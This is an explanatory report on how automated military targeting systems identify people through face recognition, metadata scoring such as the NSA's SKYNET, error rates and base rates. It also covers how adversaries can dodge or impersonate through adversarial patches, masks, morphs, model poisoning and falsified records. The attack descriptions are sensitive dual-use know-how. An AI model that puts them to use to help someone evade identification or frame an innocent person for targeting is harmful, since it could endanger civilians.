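# Adversarial manipulation of biometric and identity data in automated targeting systems

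## How a targeting system decides who someone is

An automated targeting system is software, sometimes joined to a weapon, that helps armed forces or intelligence services find people and things to attack. Some of these systems use a face, a fingerprint, a phone or a pattern of records to produce a name, or a probability that someone belongs to an enemy group. Identification that relies on the body is called biometrics, which *Legal Issues Arising From the Military Use of AI-Supported Biometrics* (Zwanenburg, 2026) defines as the automated recognition of individuals by their biological and behavioural characteristics, such as the iris, hand veins, voice and gait.

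Adversarial manipulation is deliberate interference with the data a targeting system captures or stores. For example, a wanted man may alter his face so that the system doesn't recognize him, or someone may alter a file so that the system misidentifies an innocent man as a wanted one. The deployer is the party that uses the system, and the adversary is the party that interferes with it.

A soldier can fire at a uniformed enemy without knowing his name, but names become useful when fighters wear no uniform and live among civilians. *Report on the Conference on the Law Applicable to the Use of Biometrics* (Kajander, Zwanenburg and Myshina, 2026) records that a Turkish Gendarmerie officer used the phrase "defeating anonymity" to describe what biometrics offers in such a war.

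### From the camera to the strike

In a hypothetical case, an army is hunting a militia commander, and one of its drones films a man stepping out of a car in a village street.

In the first step, capture, a camera records the man's face, probably from above, at a distance and in whatever light there is. He can change what it records without access to the army's computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Biometric Technologies and Global Security* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, mentions makeup and prosthetics, and Zwanenburg adds glasses or a hat with patterns that cause recognition errors. Showing a sensor a mask, picture or other artefact to deceive it is called a presentation attack. An alteration that lets a person go unrecognised is called dodging, and one that makes him pass for a particular other person is called impersonation.

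Software then finds the face in the frame and converts it into a template, a list of numbers that the system uses in place of the image. In current systems, a neural network trained on a large collection of images does the conversion. An adversary who can slip material into that collection can poison the model, though the man in the street does not have that kind of access. Poisoning may make the model perform worse in general, or it may add a backdoor, a hidden change that causes errors the adversary has chosen and leaves ordinary performance intact.

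The software then scores how similar the new template is to a stored one and reports a match when the score passes a threshold. The stored set is called the gallery, and a watchlist is a gallery of wanted people. An adversary can target several parts of this process, including the stored template, the photograph it was made from and the threshold. A morph, a face image blended from two people, can match both of them if it enters the gallery as a reference picture.

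The software compares templates in two ways. In verification, it checks a new template against one person's stored template, for example to decide whether a man is a particular commander. In identification, it searches the whole gallery to find out who someone is, if he is in it at all. *Biometrics and International Humanitarian Law* (Zwanenburg, 2021) describes verification as a test of whether someone is who he claims to be, which fits a soldier at the gate of a base. When an army loads one face into a system and sends a drone to look for it, the army makes that claim instead of the person being hunted. A checkpoint camera that runs every passer-by against a watchlist performs identification, and it exposes many more people to the chance of a false match, in which the system takes two different people for one.

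When the software reports a match, it has found that two lists of numbers resemble each other. The person's name, home address, relatives and alleged rank come from the record attached to the stored template. In the Los Angeles Times' *Inside Israel's AI targeting system* (2026), which covers Israeli operations in Lebanon, an anonymous specialist who had worked with defence firms lists what goes into such profiles: phone metadata, SIM card swaps, social media behaviour, sometimes banking or face recognition data, and material from partner agencies and spies on the ground. A falsehood can enter through any of these sources. An adversary need not understand face recognition to introduce one, since an informant can attach a false story to a genuine photograph of someone.

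Then a person or a rule designates the man in the record as a target. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive account by the monitoring group Airwars with the AI Now Institute, illustrates this step with a fictional man called Christo. A phone enters a watched site, and telecoms registration data link it to his name. A program uses call records, social media and camera sightings to give him a risk score of seven out of ten, the threshold at which the army in the story counts people as enemy members. Such a score is based on associations, so an adversary who can plant false ones can raise it.

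The deployer can also change the classification threshold without an adversary's involvement. In *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, published in Articles of War, legal scholar Emelie Andersin discusses AI decision support systems (AI-DSS) and cites inside sources who said that the Israeli army lowered its threshold for classifying someone as a Hamas operative, and that it then counted civil defence and police workers as operatives.

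The next step is nominally a check, but Christo's analyst has only three minutes and skips part of the evidence. Real procedures can be much slower. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that US reviewers look over pre-planned targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A US missile strike still killed more than 150 people at an elementary school in Minab, Iran. The former officials and others whom Albergotti interviewed blamed analysts for missing new walls and a separate entrance in satellite images, as well as public information about the school. The target was a building, not a person, and nobody in the article suggests that an adversary planted the error. But the reviewers had an out-of-date record and little reason to doubt it, and a forged record would have put them in much the same position.

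The attack is the last step. By then the man may have lent his car to a cousin or walked into a building with four other people, so whoever fires has to be sure that the person on the screen is still the one the camera matched. A deliberate swap at this stage would deceive the crew without changing any stored files.

### A correct match to a false record

When an army announces that it has identified a target, it may mean any of three things: that this is the person in the record, that the record is true, or that the person is a lawful target (a combatant, or a civilian while directly taking part in hostilities).

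Face recognition only helps determine whether the person on camera is the person on file. Suppose the man stepping out of the car sells tractor parts, but two years ago a competitor falsely told the army that he commanded a militia unit. An analyst filed the claim with a good photograph from the man's identity card, and nobody reviewed the claim again. The software now correctly matches the drone's footage of him to that photograph, and a test of its accuracy would count the match as a success. He is still a civilian, and more accurate software would make the army more likely to find him.

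An attack can also be unlawful when the target's record is accurate. As Andersin notes in her Articles of War article, these systems cannot assess whether someone is *hors de combat* (out of the fight because of wounds, capture or surrender). A correctly identified commander, for example, is not a lawful target while he lies unconscious in a field hospital. Writing in 2021, Zwanenburg also held that biometrics cannot determine anyone's legal status, but he thought they could help indirectly, for instance when gait or face recognition establishes that a figure is the commander of an armed group. This is right if the army already has correct information about who the commander is.

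A false match sometimes makes no legal difference. If the software misidentifies one combatant as another, the attackers kill the wrong person but have still attacked a lawful target.

The dispute over Ahmad Turmus, whom Israel killed in southern Lebanon in February 2026, is about his role in Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement and party. An Israeli officer had telephoned him by name beforehand, so his identity was hardly in doubt, and more accurate recognition would not settle the dispute. His family told the Los Angeles Times that he was a former fighter who had taken an administrative role in the group. Israel said that he was working on "military and financial matters" to rebuild Hezbollah's infrastructure.

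### Names, behaviour and scores

Armies sometimes start with a named person's record and look for the one person it describes. In an attack based on behaviour, they start with what people are doing, such as a group of men loading crates into trucks at a suspect site, and may never learn who the men were. *AI on the battlefield*, a 2026 opinion article in Dawn, uses the common term "signature strikes" for American drone attacks in Pakistan that treated military-age men as legitimate targets. An adversary gains nothing by forging a face for this kind of attack and would have to fake the behaviour instead.

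Some targeting systems score how likely a named person is to belong to an armed group. Analysts label some people as members, and the software learns what those people's data have in common and rates everyone else by resemblance. Lavender, which Israel reportedly used to rate Palestinians in Gaza from 1 to 100, worked this way, and the US National Security Agency built a behavioural profiling program, SKYNET, to pick out al-Qaeda couriers. The score is a guess about group membership, though it looks like an identification because it comes with a name attached. The system can identify a person correctly and still be wrong about what he does. Vasji Badalic, a criminologist in Slovenia, told the Los Angeles Times that relatives, propagandists and people who handle money show up as combatants because their communication patterns resemble those of combatants.

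Armies can use these methods in sequence. They put a name on a list because of a score, then use cameras and phone trackers to look for that person. By then, the uncertainty in the score may no longer be visible.

### Software that advises and weapons that select

Most publicly known systems advise people by ranking, flagging or matching, and a human approves the strike, however hastily. A weapon that selects targets itself would fire on a match without that approval. The Congressional Research Service describes how such a weapon might carry a database of biometric identifiers for preapproved human targets and search for them on its own where communications have failed. In August 2024 the service presented this as a future possibility. It said that the United States had no lethal autonomous weapons and was not known to be developing any, while manufacturers in China and Russia had said that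 they were developing them. A May 2026 article in the trade outlet Biometric Update, which summarises the service's work, still lists face databases in such weapons as a future application.

At least in principle, an adversary has a much easier task against an autonomous weapon, where a false match is enough to trigger an attack, than against an advisory system, where a person must also accept the match. That person may notice that the supposed commander is far too short or is pushing a pram. The protection depends on how carefully the person checks, and a reviewer who approves whatever appears on the screen adds very little.

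In *The hyperwar is here*, Khan and Kumar (2026) retell a New York Times account of the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, an Iranian nuclear scientist, near Tehran in November 2020. The weapon was a machine gun on a pickup truck, programmed to recognise his face. Khan and Kumar write that no human pulled the trigger, but also that members of Mossad, the Israeli spy agency, controlled the gun from thousands of kilometres away. If both statements are true, people chose the victim and face recognition helped the gun to find him. The account is second-hand and describes a secret operation, so it is poor evidence that a weapon selected its own target.

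### What armed forces are known to do with face recognition

The large-scale military use of biometrics began in Afghanistan and Iraq, mostly with fingerprints and irises. CSIAC's *What are behavioral biometrics?*, from a US defence information centre, says that checks against data on wanted individuals led to the capture of over 400 high-value targets in 2008. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, reported that the Defense Department used biometrics to capture or kill 1,700 people between 2008 and 2017. Unfortunately, the figure does not separate captures from killings, a distinction that matters because an army can release someone it has wrongly detained.

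The public record on face recognition is thinner. Israel first used it in Gaza to search for the hostages whom Hamas took on 7 October 2023, and later used it increasingly on suspected militants, according to a March 2024 New York Times report excerpted by the AI Incident Database. The report describes hundreds of Palestinians whom the program picked out, including the poet Mosab Abu Toha. A scan of his face identified him, and a program then found him on a list of wanted persons. The Jerusalem Post presents the case as a mistaken arrest. If the scan named him correctly, as the account has it, then the fault lay in the list, as it did for the tractor dealer. Abu Toha was interrogated, whereas the dealer was targeted with a missile.

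Ukraine has used face recognition to identify the dead and prisoners of war, and its forces have worked with Clearview AI, an American company that compares faces with images gathered from the public web. Manufacturers have also sold drones with face recognition for acquiring targets, and some states own them. These sales are evidence of what the manufacturers advertise, but they do not establish that the function works from the air or that anyone has killed with it.

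Zwanenburg wrote in 2021 that using biometrics for targeting was "certainly not common", though it seemed to be developing quickly. In 2025, legal scholars still found little public information about the use of face recognition to choose whom to attack. They knew of no unclassified source on how high a threshold armed forces set for it on the battlefield.

*US Army renews Clearview AI facial recognition contract for special operations* (Biometric Update, February 2026) lists the terms of the 1st Special Forces Command's purchase: five licences, a database of about 50 billion images and accuracy of at least 98 percent. In its justification, the Army refers to identifying "high-value targets". With only five licences, the users are probably analysts at a headquarters rather than soldiers in the field.

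The Army memorandum also cites an accuracy of 99.85 percent, which it credits to a US government standards body. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI contract links Army special forces to wider intelligence ecosystem* traces that figure to what appears to be the company's press release about a test on police mugshots. Scepticism about the figure seems warranted. Zwanenburg warned at the Tallinn conference, which Kajander and colleagues summarise, that accuracy in practice often falls short of what the seller advertises.

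The contract and the anonymous specialist's remark about Lebanon together make it plausible that face recognition now helps to choose people for attack. Neither documents a strike in which a face match was decisive. The closest to a documented case is the story of Fakhrizadeh's death, which is doubtful.

There also seems to be no well-known public case in which a technical attack on a biometric system led to a death. Zwanenburg mentions real compromises by deepfakes and synthetic faces or voices, but these involved systems that authenticate users. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that no such death has occurred, because a deceived army may never find out, and one that does has good reason to keep quiet.

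### Who could interfere, and from where

The targeted person usually controls only his own face, clothes, devices and habits. He has to avoid being recognized without knowing which cameras are filming him or which photographs of him the army holds.

An opposing force can do more, because it has intelligence services and sometimes the deployer's own equipment. In August 2021 the Taliban were reported to have obtained American biometric devices. The Congressional Research Service notes that two years later the Pentagon's inspector general found some parts of the department using biometric technologies that could not encrypt their data. These failures expose records, which is different from altering them. But armies also use registers that others maintain. Mounir Shehadeh, a retired Lebanese general, told the Los Angeles Times that databases of Lebanese phone subscribers and vehicle registrations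 had been open to Israel for two decades. An army that relies on a foreign register is vulnerable to false entries by the people who keep it.

A false informant does not need technical access, only a handler who believes him. He may lie for money or because of a feud, and the lie is hard to catch later in the process because every face match will correctly confirm that the army has found the man he named.

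Insiders, such as analysts, database administrators or clerks who enrol prisoners, can reach the gallery directly. They might replace a photograph, attach a template to the wrong record or change a threshold. A false entry can also affect other countries through the "ping and ring" networks Zwanenburg describes, in which one state sends biometric data to query another's database and, after a match, receives a reference number and a contact to ask for more information. The querying state could get a match on the false entry when nobody there knows who made it.

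Zwanenburg expects private companies to develop most of the systems that armed forces use, and a developer handles the training data and the model before any soldier sees them. Resellers can also be involved. The special forces command bought its Clearview licences through one, Octaris Technologies, a Virginia company founded in 2024, according to Biometric Update. Nothing in that reporting suggests that either firm has tampered with anything, but the Army is searching some 50 billion images that it did not collect and could not realistically inspect.

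## What an error rate says about the person matched

Published error rates describe how often a system is wrong in tests where the testers already know everyone's identity. When software identifies a man in drone footage as a militia commander, the army can't work out from those rates alone how likely the match is to be correct. It also needs to know how many people the system has screened and how many of them are really wanted.

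### Two errors and one threshold

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between samples from two different people that score above the threshold. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two samples from the same person that score below it. Both rates apply to single comparisons, as in verification.

A search makes many comparisons at once, so it has its own two error measures. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return somebody anyway. The false negative identification rate, or miss rate, is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them. The terms come from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of face recognition.

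Raising the threshold pushes false matches towards zero and misses towards 100 percent, and lowering it does the reverse. Only better software or better pictures can reduce both. In the talk *Face Recognition*, the NIST scientist Grother (2026) says the system's owner sets the threshold to carry out a policy. He gives an example modelled on Clearview AI's software, in which the three best candidates score 43.1, 42.8 and 16.26. With the threshold at 45, the user gets no candidates. If he lowers it to 42, the same photograph produces two leads, and if they are different people, at least one of them is the wrong person.

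Some users set no threshold, so the software always returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight most similar faces, for a person to review. If the man in the picture isn't in the gallery, the reviewer still gets eight lookalikes. Grother gives the algorithm's false alarm rate in such a case as 100 percent. Only the reviewer can then reject the false matches, and a low published false positive rate has no bearing on what the reviewer sees.

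An army hunting someone who plans attacks has a reason to lower the match threshold, since missing that person may get its own soldiers killed, but a lower threshold also matches more people who are not the target.

### More faces, more false alerts

Suppose that a system has a false match rate of one in a million, which is roughly what Apple claims for unlocking a phone with a face. The phone compares a stranger's face with one owner's. A watchlist search compares it with everyone on the list, and each comparison is another chance of an accidental resemblance. If *f* is the false match rate and *N* the number of people in the gallery, the chance of at least one false match in a search is

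1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

which is close to *N* × *f* as long as the result is small. With 10,000 records and a rate of one in a million, it comes to about 1 percent.

| People in the gallery | Chance of a false alert per search, at a false match rate of one in a million |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 12 million | over 99.9% |

At a false alert rate of one percent per search, soldiers at a busy checkpoint can expect about 50 false alerts in a day when the camera scans 5,000 people and none of them is wanted. A drone loaded with a single face is much less likely to make a false match in each search, because it compares each person with one face instead of a whole gallery. But the drone may scan many people, and after 20,000 faces the chance that it has falsely matched at least one is about 2 percent.

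The formula treats every comparison as independent, which is a simplification, since brothers, for example, look alike. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a page about its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, also warns that some search algorithms do more than run *N* separate comparisons and sort the results. The formula doesn't fit those algorithms, so their error rates have to be measured in a separate search test. In practice, a deployer with a huge gallery raises the threshold until the number of false alerts is manageable, and accepts more misses. Clearview has to do something similar, because at a false match rate of one in a million, a search of its 50 billion images would return about 50,000 false matches.

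### Precision and the base rate

Precision is the share of reported matches that are correct, which is much closer to what the army wanted to know. It depends on the base rate, the share of the people screened who really are wanted. If *b* is the base rate, *m* the miss rate and *f* now the false positive rate of the whole search, then

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

The top of the fraction counts the wanted people whom the system finds. The bottom adds everyone it flags by mistake.

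ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) reports that software from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15 percent of the people it should have found, with the false positive identification rate held at 0.001, or one search in a thousand. Suppose an army runs this software on 100,000 people in a city, ten of whom are on its watchlist. The software will almost certainly find all ten, but it will also flag about 100 of the others. Precision is therefore around 9 percent, which means that a person the system matches is probably not on the watchlist.

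Now consider the same software at a compound where 100 of the 200 people present are on the army's list. The software finds nearly all of those 100 and has a one in ten chance of flagging at least one of the other 100, so its precision is about 99.9 percent.

The trade article sums up NEC's result as correct identification 99.85 percent of the time, which is 100 minus the miss rate. The Army memorandum on Clearview happens to cite the same percentage. NEC's figure means the software finds 99.85 percent of the people who are there to be found. The figure would be the same in the city, where nine in ten matches are wrong, and in the compound, where hardly any are.

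### SKYNET's false alarms

The same arithmetic applies when software scores behaviour instead of faces. The clearest public example is SKYNET, the American program for finding al-Qaeda couriers. NSA's *SKYNET* (2012), a set of top-secret slides leaked by Edward Snowden, describes a search through Pakistani phone records. The search examined selectors, which are the phone numbers, SIMs or handset identifiers that an agency uses to find and follow people. The analysts reduced data on each phone's movements, network use and contacts to 80 features.

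The analysts had seven known courier selectors. They trained a classifier to tell six of them from ordinary Pakistani phones, tested whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this with each courier selector held out in turn. To represent ordinary phones, they used 100,000 random selectors and assumed that none belonged to a target. The first method, which measured how close a phone was to the average courier, had false alarm rates of 20 percent or more. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, did far better. When it was allowed to miss half of the couriers, it falsely flagged 0.18 percent of the random selectors, or 180 of the 100,000.

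Even a rate of 0.18 percent would produce about 99,000 false alarms across the roughly 55 million selectors the analysts wanted to scan. They later cut the rate to 0.008 percent by adding training examples, but that would still produce about 4,400. The slides don't include an estimate of the number of couriers. If there were 100, each with one phone, the results would be as follows.

| False alarm rate | Couriers found | False alarms | Precision |
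|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 50 | 99,000 | 0.05% |
| 0.008% | 50 | 4,400 | 1.1% |

Assuming 1,000 couriers instead of 100 would raise precision at the lower false alarm rate to about 10 percent, but about nine of every ten people flagged would still not be al-Qaeda couriers.

An agency doesn't have to treat everyone above a cut-off as a courier, because the classifier ranks people and the agency can start with the highest scores. Of the 500 highest scores, 21 belonged to selectors that the agency was already monitoring, including six of the top 100. A random list of 500 would have contained fewer than one. But the agency monitored people for many reasons. The Intercept's *U.S. Government Designated Prominent Al Jazeera Journalist Al Qaeda Member* (2015) reports that the visible part of the list included members of Pakistan's own spy agency and a person described only as "Sikh Extremist". The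 overlaps therefore show that the classifier found people who interested American intelligence, which is easier than finding couriers.

The true false alarm rate may be higher than 0.008 percent. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that Patrick Ball, a statistician of human rights abuses, called the method "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how the agency trained the algorithm. The slides show several weaknesses. With seven couriers, finding one more or one fewer changes the miss rate by 14 percentage points. The seven came from a few groups whose phones behaved alike, so training on six may have made the seventh unusually easy to find. The phones of couriers whom the agency had never found might behave quite differently. It is also unclear whether the analysts tested the classifier on random selectors that it had not seen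 in training. If they reused the same ones, the measured false alarm rate would be too low.

The analysts found the additional training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier", pulling out the mobile numbers and keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns. This trains the software on what analysts already thought a courier looked like. The false alarm rate fell, but the held-out couriers ranked slightly lower than before by the slides' measure.

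Any error rate depends on the people the target is compared with. In early experiments, the simple averaging method had reached an equal error rate (the point where misses and false alarms are equally common) of 10 to 20 percent. The analysts then compared the same couriers only with phones seen in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan, and noted that performance was "much worse". It fell because the people in this narrower group were more similar to the couriers.

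### Ahmad Zaidan

The highest-scoring selector that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. His slide shows his photograph and describes him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who works for Al Jazeera. He told The Intercept that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group.

Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden several times and received his taped messages. Another presentation on SKYNET lists some of the behaviour the program looked for, such as trips from Peshawar to Lahore and back, overnight travel and visits to airports. A reporter who covers militants does all of these things. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ, 2015) objected that the agency was treating ordinary newsgathering as evidence of terrorism. Letters found in bin Laden's house support Zaidan's account, since they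 discuss him as a journalist whose documentary al-Qaeda hoped to influence.

Zaidan already had a number on an American terrorist watchlist, so somebody had apparently opened a file on him before SKYNET scored him. The software may also have been right that his phone moved like a courier's, so calling this an algorithm's false alarm would be too simple. The score and the old file seem to confirm each other, but both may rest on the same fact, that he knew people in al-Qaeda. A test that counts already monitored people as successes would count him as a success.

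No public source connects a particular drone strike to a SKYNET score, and the NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about what it did with the people it flagged. Zaidan was alive and still running the bureau in 2015. Privacy International summarises an argument that SKYNET may have led to deaths, which starts from the 2,500 to 4,000 people American drones had killed since 2004. SKYNET can't account for all of those deaths, because analysts still called its results preliminary in June 2012. There is better evidence that metadata was used in targeting generally. Leaked documents show that drone operators often relied partly on metadata and phone tracking to identify targets, and Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata".

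### What the face tests measure

Face recognition has a much better record than SKYNET. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that it came first in every mugshot category in the most recent results from NIST's search test, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It also reports making over 40 percent fewer errors in searches with border photographs than its 2025 entry did. This is the company's own account, and a 40 percent cut means little without the starting rate. NEC's 2024 figure of 0.15 percent is more informative because it gives both kinds of error.

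Error rates depend on where the testers set the threshold. *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, from the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, describes NIST's 2023 miss rates, measured with false positives limited to 0.003, three times NEC's limit. Two vendors can therefore advertise miss rates that aren't comparable.

Grother demonstrated how good the best software is by putting his own 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people and searching for it with ten algorithms. They ranked him first, with high scores, when given photographs of him in shadow, in full profile and with his head pitched at 55 degrees, some taken more than a decade after the portrait. The software failed on a few pictures. The test involved only one cooperative man, but it suggests that a steep camera angle may not be enough to hide a face.

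Face recognition misses more people after a long gap in time if they were young when first photographed. Grother reports that a 2024 Clearview algorithm, searching ten years after enrolment, missed 15.5 percent of girls and 22.3 percent of boys who had been young teenagers in the original photograph. It recognised people aged 30 to 60 best. An army that photographs fourteen-year-old boys at a checkpoint and searches for them when they are men will miss many more of them than the headline rate suggests.

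Poor pictures are the other main cause of misses. NIST (2019), a report on search, attributed most of the remaining errors to ageing, facial injury and bad images. It found that in at least 5 percent of images, the right person often came first but with a score too low to distinguish a true match from a false one. Algorithms have improved since, but a deployer who sets the threshold high enough to exclude the false matches will still exclude these true ones.

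### Whose face it is

A false match rate is an average over many people, and some are far more likely to be falsely matched than others. Grother shows results for one search algorithm whose threshold NIST had set for a false positive rate of 0.002, or one search in 500. The rate was about 1 in 1,300 for men born in Eastern Europe and 1 in 16 for women born in East Asia.

NIST attributes false matches of this kind mainly to the anatomical similarity of faces, and sometimes to developers training the model on too few people from the group concerned. It finds them even in pristine pictures. Bad photography causes misses instead, such as when a camera underexposes dark skin or nobody adjusts it for a very tall person.

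Another of Grother's examples covers men aged 20 to 35 and one verification algorithm, with the same threshold for everybody. The algorithm wrongly matched different Polish men in about 1 in 24,000 comparisons, different Iraqi men in about 1 in 6,000, and different men from the worst-affected regions in about 1 in 1,600. A deployer who tests the software on Polish men and uses it on men from the worst-affected regions gets about fifteen times as many false matches as expected.

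False matches are more likely in war, because a watchlist of suspected militants consists largely of men of similar age from the same region, and so do the crowds in which the army looks for them. NIST notes that demographic effects grow when both the gallery and the people searched come from an affected group. A false match rate calculated from random pairs, which may compare an old woman from Mexico with a young man from Kenya, would understate how often the system makes false matches in these crowds.

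The problem is worse in some software than in others. NIST's study of demographic effects (2019) found that some search algorithms avoided the high false positive rates of others, and that the most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate. A buyer can therefore reduce the problem by choosing software carefully and testing it on the people it will be used on.

Police use of face recognition gives an idea of what happens when a system is accurate on average but matches the wrong person. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States as of March 2026. Porcha Woodruff was detained for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although footage showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Calculating an error rate would also require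 the number of searches and the number of mistakes that never came to light. But the people arrested had lawyers, courts and reporters to help establish the error, and most people on a battlefield do not.

### At long range and from the air

NIST's best-known results come from mugshots, visa pictures and border photographs. Its benchmarks, as Grother lists them, include searches for uncooperative people in video, but none consists of faces filmed from aircraft. NIST therefore has no figure for the drone over the village street that could be compared with NEC's 0.15 percent.

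The video test is the closest comparison. Biometric Update's 2017 article *NIST report reveals the difficulties of identifying faces in video images* reports that good results required a good algorithm, a dedicated design effort and a team of experts from several fields. Legal scholars writing in 2025 contrasted success rates above 99 percent for purpose-made photographs with error rates of 20 percent or more when a picture shows someone in motion or lacks a clear background. The 20 percent is a rough figure that combines false matches and misses.

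Distance mostly reduces the number of pixels in a face, which can make the software more likely to match it to the wrong person. Grother reports that when NIST's testers shrank faces to 32 by 24 pixels, pictures of different people could receive high similarity scores, and the false match rate at a given threshold rose. False matches and misses also rose as heads turned away from the camera. The software has to produce a list of numbers for any face, and tiny or turned faces seem to produce lists that resemble each other.

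A threshold that the deployer chose using passport photographs may be too low for images from a drone, and a false match could get the wrong person killed. Nobody can know how much too low it is without tests on the camera, altitude and population in question. Armed forces may have run such tests, but they would have reason to keep the results secret, and outsiders cannot check a claim that the system is accurate from the air.

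### Errors that somebody chooses

All of these rates measure accidental errors. NIST measures false matches by comparing pictures of different people who weren't trying to look alike, and misses by comparing pictures of people who, with few exceptions, weren't trying to hide. A false match rate of one in a million means a randomly chosen stranger has a one in a million chance of being mistaken for the commander.

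An adversary deliberately tries to maximise the similarity score in impersonation and to minimise it in dodging, as Grother explains. Among several million men there are probably a few who would match the commander by accident, and an adversary who could find one of them would have a false match that works nearly every time. The published rate would still correctly describe how rare such men are. That rarity protects the army against coincidental matches but does little to stop an adversary who searches for such a man.

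Deliberate errors do not average out. An accidental false match in one video will often disappear in the next, when the light or the angle is different, so a second look is useful. But a disguise or altered record that works against a particular model may keep working every time the army looks, and on every other camera that runs the same model.

The miss rate has the same problem. People on a watchlist have more reason than anyone to hide their faces, so the 0.15 percent applies least to the people the army most wants to find. Grother says that a face search will succeed 100 percent of the time if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old, the new one is reasonably good, and nobody has manipulated the image.

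NIST has separate benchmarks for detecting morphs and "subversive" photographs, and it keeps them out of the search results. That is sensible, because a rate for deliberately caused errors depends on assumptions about who is attacking, what they know and how many times they can try. Multiplying that rate by the number of passers-by wouldn't predict the number of false alerts, because the adversary decides whether to cause any. Even a well-run test would only measure how the system handles the tricks the testers had thought of.

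## Deceiving the camera: dodging and impersonation

A wanted man who alters his face is trying to change the template that the software computes from it. A scarf may be enough, but researchers have been more interested in alterations that prevent a match while leaving most of the face visible. They have tested these mostly on digital images, and less often on volunteers in front of a camera. None of the experiments described here involved a military system that identifies people.

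### Why a small change can have a large effect

Face recognition software commonly treats each template as an arrow and scores two templates by the angle between them. The score is close to 1 when the arrows point the same way, as they do for two good pictures of the same person, and much lower for pictures of two different people.

Brightening or darkening a single pixel shifts the score very slightly. For small changes, the shifts add up:

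change in score ≈ *g*₁*d*₁ + *g*₂*d*₂ + … + *g*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *d* is the change in a pixel, *g* is how strongly the score responds to that pixel, and *n* is the number of pixels. Random changes, such as camera noise, raise the score at some pixels and lower it at others, so they mostly cancel out. An adversary who can work out or estimate the *g* values can choose changes that all move the score in the same direction.

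Several widely used models shrink each face to 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 pixels. Suppose the change at each pixel moves the score by only 0.00005. Random changes would typically move the total by about 0.006, whereas coordinated ones would move it by about 0.63, which could easily turn a match into a non-match. Real models aren't linear, so this calculation is only a rough guide for larger changes.

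Something worn on a real face covers only part of the picture and has to keep working as light, angle and expression change. Its designer therefore makes bolder changes to a smaller area, and other people can usually see them.

### Leaving one region or reaching another

A new template matches a man's stored template if it falls within the region around it where similarity passes the threshold. Dodging succeeds if his new template lands anywhere outside that region, while impersonation requires it to land inside the region around one particular other person's template. Because a template contains hundreds of numbers, very few of the many directions out of a man's own region lead to any given stranger's.

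Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, tested both dodging and impersonation with patches pasted digitally onto pictures. In the impersonation test against FaceNet, a well-known recognition model, the patches raised the average similarity to the intended person from 18 to 48 percent. Average similarity to the real person fell only from 75 to 69 percent, so the altered faces were still closer to their owners than to the people they were meant to imitate. About 27 percent of attempts passed the threshold. A second model accepted 54 percent, but it was poor at telling people apart, giving unrelated people an average similarity of 68 percent even without the patches.

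The dodging tests used pictures of whole pedestrians and software that follows a person from one camera to the next. A score for how high the software ranked the right person's pictures fell from 72 percent to 0.4 percent when the patch was tested on a model that had not been used to design it. Patches made to look natural lowered the score only to 43 percent. The dodging and impersonation tests used different pictures and models, so they don't measure exactly how much harder impersonation is, but the results fit the geometric argument that it is harder.

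A higher threshold makes dodging easier and impersonation harder, because it shrinks the region that counts as a match for each person. An army that lowers its threshold for fear of missing a commander makes it harder for him to dodge, but easier for someone else to match him, deliberately or by accident.

An impostor can also present several faces and hope for an accidental match. His chance of success is at most about the number of tries multiplied by the false match rate. With 30 tries at a rate of one in a million, that is 0.003 percent. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) uses this bound as its baseline and reports that, under its assumptions, earlier attacks with "master faces", images meant to match many people at once, did no better. An impersonation rate therefore means little without the false match rate at which the researchers measured it.

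### Patterns that exploit the model and masks that imitate a person

A silicone mask of the commander works because it looks like him. It would probably deceive several models, and it might deceive a soldier. An adversarial pattern doesn't have to look like anyone. It exploits the way a particular model responds to pixels, so a different model may be unaffected. When a pattern designed on one model also deceives another, researchers say it transfers.

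The terms "adversarial attack" and "presentation attack" overlap in formal usage. *Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) lists adversarial glasses and patches projected onto faces as tools for presentation attacks, alongside ordinary 3D masks. The difference still matters to the deployer, because a detector that looks for mask texture may pass a painted face, and a model retrained to ignore a pattern may still accept a good likeness.

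How well a pattern works also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its internal values. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have those values and can at best submit pictures and read the scores. Kilany and Mahfouz (2025), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, doubt that attackers have white-box access in practice, since developers usually keep their models private.

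In 2016, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues showed that adversarial patterns could work outside a computer by printing them on eyeglass frames. Claudel and colleagues report that the frames had success rates of up to 97 percent for dodging and 75 percent for impersonation. When they compared impersonation methods themselves, however, the success rate was 9.1 percent for the frames and 4.7 percent for a patterned hat. The gap shows how much a success rate depends on the system under attack. It doesn't show that the original result was wrong, because the figures come from different tests.

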